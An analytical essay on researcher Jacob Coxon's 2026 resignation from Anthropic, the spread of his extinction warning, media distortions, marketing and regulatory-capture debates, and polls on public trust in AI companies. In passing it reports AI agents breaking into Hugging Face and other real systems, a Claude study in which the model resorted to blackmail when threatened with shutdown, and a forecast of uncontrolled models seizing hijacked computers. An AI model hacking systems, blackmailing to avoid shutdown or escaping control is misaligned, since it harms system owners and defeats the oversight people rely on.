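Jacob Coxon was more junior than most of the people who had left AI companies with a warning, but he reached a far larger audience. A British mathematician, he was 27 when he resigned and had worked on *pretraining*, the phase in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he started at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he had arranged to switch from training models to research on making them safer.

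### What the thread claimed

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, San Francisco time, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In the best-known sentence, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press, and he had heard the same people express fear in private.

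He then offered a different explanation for each company of why people who believe this still build it. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff have not really absorbed what is at stake. At Anthropic they have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first despite the risk. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be taking. He thought only extraordinary confidence that no better course exists would justify trying to solve alignment in a hurry. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In his last post, he urged researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions.

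The new information in the thread was Coxon's testimony about his colleagues' beliefs. The thread contains no document or test result, and the only event it mentions, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues said in private, and they could confirm or deny his account.

His charge of irresponsibility has less evidence to support it. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, though he worried that the pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps. So his accusation is about taking part in the race at all, and readers who think the race is unavoidable have little reason to agree with him.

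He had also spent less time at Anthropic than the thread's three years "at both" companies might suggest. Axios put it at four months, which fits the May start date that Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* takes from the Washington Post. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a hostile account in a conservative outlet, says less than two months. Anthropic's shares vest only after six months, so on Axios's figures he left two months too early to receive any. Although he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, he still held shares in it.

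### Hubinger's reply and the company's response

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the same evening, saying Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

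Other current staff also commented. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% if nothing is done to reduce it.

These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues honestly, but much weaker evidence that the colleagues are right, since people who do similar work in the same few companies are likely to share any *knowledge bias* he has. Hubinger also confirmed a little less than he seemed to, because his estimate runs to 2036, while Coxon had written of the end of this decade.

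The estimate was not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects to all such figures because nobody has a framework for assigning the probabilities. That is a reasonable objection to the precision of "10%", but not a reason to think the true risk is lower.

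Hubinger soon posted a clarification. He wrote that present models carry a low risk and that he was concerned about future systems that might improve themselves until they were beyond human control. Anthropic referred CNN to this post when asked for comment. It told Bloomberg that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases. In these statements, Anthropic neither disputed nor adopted Hubinger's figure. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

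### Why this warning spread

The resignation post drew more than 100 million views within about two days, according to Bloomberg's count in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). The total later passed 170 million. By comparison, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026.

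Some of the early reach was planned. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. The story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, according to the pseudonymous blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread in advance and revised it with a friend, and he says he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. When Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all". That seems to conflict with his requests to share the thread, unless he took the question to mean organisations.

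Lambert considers this kind of preparation normal and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the result. Preparation can explain a good first hour, but not much of the difference between 1 million views and 170 million, because AI safety groups had been trying to get this sort of attention for years.

#### Confirmation by serving staff

paddo attributes the reach to the replies. Earlier leavers had met with silence from their former colleagues, and this time the head of alignment science agreed and attached a number. CNN's report, which Scripps News carried, also says that the thread gained attention after Hubinger commented.

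The timing is compatible with this. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton after three and a half hours and Marks after six, according to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs. Most of the views came later.

But senior employees had already spoken up that summer without drawing similar attention. More than a thousand current employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning a day or two before Coxon resigned. Confirmation from inside the companies therefore doesn't explain the reaction to Coxon on its own, since the July statement offered more of it and got less attention.

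#### The summer's incidents

The Hugging Face break-in gave people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague at Fortune who gives this as one reason the thread spread. That same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during security tests, and OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that these events later dried out.

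Leike and Sharma both resigned before the break-in, so the explanation fits their smaller audiences. The July statement is again harder to explain, because its signatories published it after the break-in.

#### Public pessimism

Ghaffary attributes the attention partly to Americans' persistent pessimism about AI. The National adds that anger over data centres, electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections.

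Two posts from February 2026 help test this explanation. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* describes an article on X by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, who told readers that AI was about to take their jobs. Shumer's article reached 33 million views, while Sharma's letter reached about 1 million. The public's mood can hardly explain so large a gap between posts from the same month, but the texts might, because Shumer told readers plainly what would happen to them and Sharma's letter was vague.

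Shumer's article spread even though many readers dismissed it as a disguised advertisement. A warning can evidently spread without being credible, so Coxon's view count does not measure how many people believed him.

#### The size of the claim

Coxon's claim was as plain as Shumer's and far larger. Leike had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of management that readers outside the industry could easily overlook. Lambert thinks fear is the easiest story to follow.

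A stark claim does not guarantee an audience, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had tried for years to publicise the danger with little success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). He had never been an employee describing what his colleagues said in private.

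| Warning | Views on X | After the July break-in? | Said plainly that AI could kill everyone? | Public backing from serving AI company staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | Little or none |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | No | No | Little or none |
| Shumer, February 2026 | 33 million | No | No, it concerned jobs | Not applicable |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | No comparable count | Yes | No | Yes, they wrote it |
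| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 170 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coxon's thread is the only one with a "yes" in all three columns, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed, but it does suggest that the wording mattered a good deal. The July statement had the incidents, the public mood and the senior names behind it, but it lacked a blunt sentence about death and a person for reporters to interview. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists several of the same causes and admits that he is not sure why this resignation drew so much attention. His uncertainty is reasonable, because there is only one case of this size and posts on X spread partly because they are already spreading.

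### Danger, stock listings or a divided industry

Most early reports treated the resignation as news about danger. Euronews' *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026) used "catastrophe" in its headline and connected Coxon's exit to the summer's containment failures and to a push in Congress to ban superintelligence. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* features Hubinger's estimate and omits the resignation. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* treated that estimate as less alarming than his admission that Anthropic had no sufficient plan. This is arguably the better news judgement, because outsiders can't check a personal probability, but the head of alignment science should know whether his company has a plan.

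The business press could also cover the resignation as a financial story, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and might list as soon as mid-October, when investors could value it at nearly $2 trillion. That made a resignation over safety a risk for investors too, and Garfinkle expected the markets eventually to test the public's fears.

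The Israeli business newspaper Globes went furthest. Its headline, *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, credits a 27-year-old researcher's tweet with delaying a trillion-dollar listing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Fortune that the company would not list in 2026, citing safety concerns. But the Globes article says Coxon may only have prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had planned anyway, and Nolan had reported the day after the thread that OpenAI's timetable was already slipping towards 2027.

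Other coverage presented a divided industry. The National set the warnings beside a post by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, celebrating OpenAI's newest model with the words "AGI has arrived". Kleine Zeitung quoted Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking your air-conditioning technician about climate change. This objection to Coxon's competence has some force, since pretraining is not alignment research, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose job is alignment research. Stanciuc saw the industry as more trapped than divided, since everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

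Townhall presented the story as a publicity operation, citing the early reposts by AI safety advocates and a $20,000 scholarship that Coxon received in 2022 from a foundation that funds such work. It conceded that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

### What changed in the retelling

The clearest error is in the CNN text on the Scripps News site, which says Hubinger believes the chance is "under 10%" over the next decade. His post says ">10%", and Stanciuc, CBS News, The National and others reproduce it that way. Someone may have misread the symbol when turning it into words. The mistake changes a minimum into a maximum. "Under 10%" could mean one in a million, so a reader could find it reassuring.

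Dates also changed in the coverage. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, in *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*, reported Coxon as saying that AI could kill humanity within ten years, but he had written "by the end of the decade". This made his deadline several years later, roughly the same as Hubinger's.

The Free Press Journal's profile of Coxon added a condition to Hubinger's estimate, presenting it as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The post that other outlets quote doesn't include this condition. Adding it changes the figure from a forecast, which presumably allows for whatever governments end up doing, into an argument for a policy.

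Other changes made the warning seem to come from more people or more important ones, or to have reached a larger audience. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) has a plural headline but reports one researcher's resignation. Stanciuc calls Hubinger, who leads a research team, an "executive". Kleine Zeitung says that 171 million people read Coxon's message, but X counts views, which can include several by the same person.

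Only some of the coverage included Hubinger's clarification. The National's early report gives his estimate without it. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* includes it, as does a short item by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. Readers who saw only the first post could easily have concluded that Hubinger was talking about the chatbot on their phone.

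### Whom reporters ask about AI risk

Before 2026, extinction was a fairly minor theme in news about AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, sorted the harms described in coverage from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks were the most prominent, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The balance also varied with the outlet's political leaning. Coxon's thread therefore brought many news audiences a subject their usual outlets had covered relatively little, which may have made it seem newer than it was.

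Older research suggests that reporters depend heavily on the industry for stories and sources. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may well have changed.

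The Coxon coverage often fits the same pattern, even though the news was bad for the companies. The National's report names eight people, six of whom had worked for or led technology companies. The other two were politicians. Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that same week. The Los Angeles Times turned to a source outside the companies, but that source was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone.

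Reporters have a practical reason for these choices, because few people outside the companies know what happens inside them. As a result, one article can include four or five experts who all learned about the danger in much the same place. Talking Points Memo instead turned to Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found the account of how people at the two companies think plausible and disconcerting.

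## When a warning is read as marketing or a bid for favourable rules

For years, people had accused AI companies of using warnings as marketing, so Coxon told readers that his was "not a marketing stunt". The accusation tends to combine three suspicions, and clearing a speaker of one does not clear them of the others. One is that talk of danger advertises the power of the product. Another is that it frightens governments into passing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The third, which falls most often on former employees, is that they benefit from leaving, through a rival company, a book, funding or fame.

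Motives are especially hard to test at Anthropic, because acting on conviction and seeking profit usually lead to the same decisions. Zarkesh argued in his letter that people who trust their own company more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Sincere and cynical executives would therefore both build the strongest model they could, and both might describe it as dangerous. Cases where fear of AI and financial interest favour different decisions are better evidence of motive, but there are few of them.

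### Danger as advertising

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that Coxon and Dario Amodei help to sell AI with their warnings, whether or not they intend to. He says companies with enormous valuations have to persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI could do that, he suggests, handling a customer's email looks easy. He also accepts that the risks can be real.

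Those concessions make his argument hard to refute, but they also make it less damaging than it first appears. The argument is about the effect of a warning, and an honest, accurate warning would have the same effect, so a reader could agree with all of it and still not know whether Coxon is sincere or right.

Other critics allege that companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in his letter *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* that much of the hype about danger comes from leading companies that want their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful, and so compare it to nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar accusation against a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, saying that criminals might misuse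 it. Fast Company reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon afterwards released its own security tool and restricted access to that too.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, mainly to criticize critics, including academics and journalists, who accept a company's inflated account of its product but respond with alarm instead of excitement. A critic can do this with nothing to gain. A former insider accused of criti-hype is therefore being accused of credulity, and evidence that they made a sacrifice doesn't answer that charge, though evidence about the technology might. The claim that AI systems could kill everyone is still a forecast, but the claim that they can be dangerous hackers no longer depends on the word of the companies selling them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had little reason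 to advertise a competitor's models.

#### Whether executives behave like advertisers

If danger sold AI, we would expect advertisements to mention it. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other commercials he mentions suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. At about the time of the Mythos announcement, Fast Company's columnist received a promotional email from ChatGPT that suggested asking it to draft a polite text to reschedule a meeting. The companies seem to pay to promote convenience and discuss catastrophe in essays and interviews instead. Perhaps they use warnings of catastrophe to appeal to investors rather than consumers, but that theory is narrower than the usual one.

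An advertiser would also choose to mention dangers that make the product look good. The warning that Mythos is too good at finding security holes fits this theory, because people who defend computer networks want a tool that can find them. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence does not fit, because nobody wants to buy a product that its maker cannot control. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, a Russian newspaper article, reports Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a "swarm" of uncontrolled models might take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast does not fit for the same reason, and it is also risky as marketing because everyone will be able to see within about a year whether it came true.

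If the warnings were marketing, executives should also sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon said that they speak carefully to the press and more fearfully to colleagues, and several people still at the companies agreed. These witnesses are not neutral, but they are better placed than anyone else to know. I think their account is the best evidence that the fear is not an act.

The public has not warmed to AI, which raises the question of whether the talk of danger has worked as marketing. In a March 2026 NBC poll cited by Fast Company, 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a column in the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, includes the builders' own estimates of the risk of catastrophe among the reasons for public distrust. It compares the situation to Russian roulette, with the people who loaded the gun asking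 for trust. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has blamed "doomers" for the backlash, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*.

Ng agrees that the hype has done "real damage" to trust in the field, and describes it as a self-inflicted wound. The campaign he and Serazio describe therefore seems to be failing with the general public, though it could still be succeeding with business customers and investors, who matter more to the companies' revenue. Its failure with the public doesn't rule out cynical motives, but the longer the companies continue with a message that makes people dislike them, the less likely it seems that they chose it to be popular.

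Press coverage of a warning can also promote the person giving it. Amodei gave Axios his 38-page essay of January 2026 before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced him as the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business in the same sentence that relayed his warning of "real danger". Quartz wrote that the essay "also reads as a positioning statement". The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the common charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, on the grounds that he takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong. This counts only modestly in his favour, since a clever positioning statement would include the same concessions.

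#### Whether leavers do

The suspicion that warnings are marketing is less plausible when they come from former employees, who have no product to sell and often criticize the companies they left. David Robinson, for example, wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken, which seems unlikely to help sell ChatGPT.

A former employee who still holds shares in an AI company gains if the public comes to think of AI as immensely powerful. Coxon held shares in OpenAI when he posted his thread, though he has since pledged to donate them. Even before that pledge, it would have been odd for him to try to raise their value by accusing the company of gambling with people's lives and suggesting that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary. His thread may have worked as an advertisement in Serazio's sense, but it is a poor example of a deliberate one.

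### Rules that suit the largest companies

*Regulatory capture* happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It works mostly through fixed costs. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. A start-up with $40 million would spend half, and one with $10 million would close. The large company would pay more but still benefit, because it would have fewer competitors.

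Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, so they cannot supervise what people do with them. A law that made these developers responsible for later misuse might end the practice. Ng had this in mind when he warned against stirring up fear to "lobby governments to pass laws that stymie competing products". In the same letter he complained that 60 Minutes had misled viewers about an Anthropic study in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. He wrote that skilled researchers had worked hard to get the model to resort to blackmail, and that many viewers concluded it had done so naturally.

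The most prominent accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

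Amodei published a reply a week later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge Sacks actually made, because a law that exempts small companies would do little to destroy them.

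This answer is weaker against a different version of the charge, which concerns rivals of Anthropic's own size. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's view that legislation should begin by requiring every frontier AI company to follow certain transparency practices. Anthropic already does a good deal of this voluntarily, so a law would help it by putting the same burden on its competitors. But a company that sincerely believed in transparency, and did not want to lose ground by practising it alone, would ask for the same law. As far as I can see, the public can't tell from the request alone whether Anthropic is seeking an advantage or acting on that belief.

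Amodei has also asked for more than transparency. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, summarised his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proposing that powerful models should have to pass technical tests and audits before release, as aircraft do. The commenter called it "regulatory capture propaganda". This comment is not evidence of what Anthropic intends, but it is fair to worry that such rules could exclude small firms. Tests before release cost much more than publishing reports, and the effect on small firms would depend on where a law set the threshold.

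#### What the record says about executives

The capture theory predicts that the largest companies will keep asking for strict rules once they are large enough to benefit, but OpenAI's Sam Altman has not. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and many people called that an attempt to shut out competitors. Two years later, when OpenAI was much richer and had more to gain from licensing, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Perhaps he did not mean his first proposal seriously, or perhaps he changed his mind about the drawbacks, but neither explanation fits a steady campaign for protective rules.

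Anthropic has been more consistent, which makes both self-interest and sincere belief more plausible explanations for its warnings. Its accusers have interests too. Sacks had spent his career investing in start-ups, Ng's company teaches people to use AI and does worse if they fear it, and Altman competes with Anthropic directly. If having a stake is a reason to discount a warning, it is also a reason to discount these accusations. Vinsel and Serazio have less at stake, and neither bases his argument on regulation.

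#### Sincere people and useful laws

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted to sell alcohol without competition. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, comparing sincere believers in the danger to the Baptists and chief executives to the bootleggers.

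The suspicion of regulatory capture can apply to former insiders' proposals without accusing the insiders of anything. They usually no longer benefit from rules that protect their old company, unless they kept shares or joined a rival, but they may still ask for such rules. If a government required AI companies to operate like nuclear power stations, as Robinson wants, hardly anyone except today's leading companies could afford to build advanced AI. Robinson might defend that outcome on the grounds that very few should be building it.

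Not every former insider's proposal would give large companies an advantage. The Right to Warn letter of 2024 asked companies to let their staff speak about risks, which costs a start-up almost nothing and is most awkward for the companies with the most to hide. It is hard to see how this would help OpenAI or Google commercially. Where a rule does favour large companies, that is a reason to design it carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

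### Amodei's September essay and the stock market listings

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes it as a long call for the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and says that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

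The endorsements are evidence against the plan being one company's attempt to gain on its rivals, but they support the view that it serves the companies' shared interest in competing less. Altman had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing only that spring, and he would be unlikely to support a plan that he thought would damage OpenAI. But each company spends billions on training new models largely because the others do. An agreement to slow down would save them money, preserve their lead over smaller firms, and let them earn more from the models they already have. Airlines could make the same argument for agreeing to fly fewer planes, and could probably cite safety benefits too.

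Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, this could look like collusion and breach American antitrust law, which exists partly to prevent such agreements. Sincere companies would face this obstacle as well as greedy ones, so it doesn't reveal their motive. The fact that Anthropic volunteered to let in outside evaluators who could embarrass it is better evidence of motive, because companies in a cartel generally prefer that nobody sees what they are doing.

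The planned stock market listings strengthen the suspicion, and Serazio treats them as the obvious context for the warnings. Anything Amodei says about the power of AI may affect a very large sale of shares. A company selling shares also has to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue it for hiding them. Its lawyers may therefore be glad to have warnings on record as legal protection, a motive separate from both conscience and hype.

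The essay's proposal is harder to explain as marketing. Investors who value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion would be paying for growth, and Amodei was telling them that it should slow down. If he wanted the warning to raise the share price, his proposed remedy seems to work against that. Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 would be an even more expensive form of marketing, unless the delay was coming anyway.

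I think the marketing reading explains the essay's timing fairly well but its content badly, and the cartel reading explains the coordination but not the evaluators. Readers who already thought Amodei was sincere would find little in the essay to change their minds, and the same is probably true of readers who thought he was not.

### What a leaver can gain

Anthropic's history is the strongest reason to suspect the motives of people who leave AI companies over safety. Amodei left his job as OpenAI's vice-president of research at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. Concern about safety helped the new company raise money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about extinction from AI, led its first large investment round. The same concern helped attract staff, including Coxon. Within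 six years, the founders' company was possibly worth more than OpenAI.

A cynic could reasonably conclude that leaving on principle was the most profitable career move in the industry. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left because arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. In January 2026 he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Even if they do, the remaining fifth will be enormous, and the pledge would not reduce their influence or prestige, which may matter more to some people than money.

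The suspicion does not quite fit the founders, because they made no major public warning when they left. They became rich by building a successful company, which shows what former insiders can gain by leaving rather than by warning. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in 2024 without predicting a catastrophe, founded a company called Thinking Machines Lab, and had raised about $2 billion for it by the following summer. Researchers with this kind of experience can become wealthy whether or not they warn the public, and probably more easily if they don't.

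Some people who warned have clearly done well:

- Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful models, and in the same month he registered xAI, which now competes with OpenAI.
- Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities on leaving in May 2024 and joined Anthropic before the end of the month.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner turned his forecasts of rapid progress into an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

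Of these, Musk's case looks worst, since a pause would have given his new company time to catch up. Leike's is easier to defend, because someone who thinks one company neglects safety will prefer to work at another that seems to take it seriously, and to outsiders this would look the same as joining a rival for the money. Aschenbrenner's investors were paying for his forecasts, which gives him a reason to keep making dramatic ones, but he also loses money if he is wrong, a discipline that few other people who talk about the future of AI have.

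Others gained less, at least financially. Geoffrey Hinton left at 75 and did not start a company. Daniel Kokotajlo went on to run a nonprofit that publishes forecasts. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, whereas someone who wanted to profit from resigning would surely have waited.

Fame is harder to rule out as a motive, especially for people who resigned after Coxon became famous. Before September 2026, a researcher who resigned with a warning could expect a few days of attention, but anyone who has done so since knows that it can make a person famous. The possible reward for an insincere warning has therefore gone up, so by the costly-signal argument each new warning should count for a little less unless the speaker also gives up more. This is rather unfair to Bilal Chughtai, Robinson and Zarkesh, who may have decided to leave for reasons unconnected with Coxon's success,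 but listeners can't know that.

Nobody has compared the later careers of people who gave a warning when they left with those of people of similar seniority who left quietly. That comparison would show whether giving a warning helps a person's career. Without it, both sides choose their own examples, and there are now enough former insiders to support either view.

### How far the public distrusts the companies

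Americans mostly distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. In an earlier Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, conducted in March and described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5% said that the organisations developing AI represent people's interests and 47% said that they don't.

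Younger adults are no more trusting. CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, at least 65% distrusted each leader. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Altman at 31% and Musk at 30%. Amodei got 24%, ahead of only Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the Pentagon and US immigration authorities.

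Amodei may be less trusted than Altman because he is less well known, rather than because of his warnings. He is less famous than Altman or Musk, and people may be reluctant to say that they trust a stranger. Respondents seem to have had no way to say they had never heard of someone, since Nadella's 35% trust and the minimum of 65% distrust add up to 100%.

British opinion is similar. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* gives these figures for the share of people with an unfavourable view of each industry:

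| Industry | Unfavourable |
|---|---|
| Social media | 64% |
| AI | 59% |
| Energy utilities | 54% |
| Arms manufacturers | 52% |
| Big Tech | 50% |
| News media | 50% |
| Fast food | 49% |

Tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular than AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* But AI companies do worse than missile makers, which is striking because the AI industry promises to cure diseases. People who use AI every day are the exception, as 41% view the companies favourably and 34% unfavourably. Among those who never use it, 76% view them unfavourably. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

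Some of this distrust concerns money and power. King's College London found that 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks easier, so many respondents must have believed in both kinds of motive. But the question was about why companies promote AI, and someone who thinks they promote it for power might still fully believe them when they call it dangerous.

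#### The poll that asked about sincerity

Public First asked 2,064 American adults directly about the warnings in an online poll for Politico on 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's thread and immediately after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Landymore calls the doubters "a loud minority", which seems right.

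Taken together, this poll and Quinnipiac's indicate that half of Americans think the leaders are sincere but only about a quarter have much trust in them. If so, at least roughly a quarter think the leaders are sincere without having much trust in them. This calculation is rough because the polls were about two weeks apart and used different questions and samples. Still, it suggests that many people can distinguish between believing that someone is sincere and being willing to rely on him, much as participants did in the experiments by Wallace and colleagues on bias and dishonesty.

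General distrust is therefore a poor measure of whether people think the warnings are sincere. About a quarter of Americans dismiss them as a sales pitch, far fewer than a reader might guess from Quinnipiac's 74%.

The Politico question offered marketing as the alternative to genuine belief, so we can't learn much from it about how many people suspect a bid for favourable rules. It also had no clear answer for people who think, as Serazio does, that a warning can be sincere and still promote the product. More importantly, the question was about leaders. There seems to be no published poll on whether people think former employees mean what they say, or suspect them of seeking money or fame, so we can't tell whether the public trusts them more or less than the executives.

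### Why distrust helps some leavers and hurts others

Distrust of a company affects a former employee's credibility differently depending on what the warning says. Robinson told readers that OpenAI was careless. Someone who already distrusted OpenAI would find this easy to believe, and the company's reply would do little to change their mind because it came from the accused. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A former insider who says the same has a large audience that already partly agrees, which makes the accusation more persuasive whether or not it is true.

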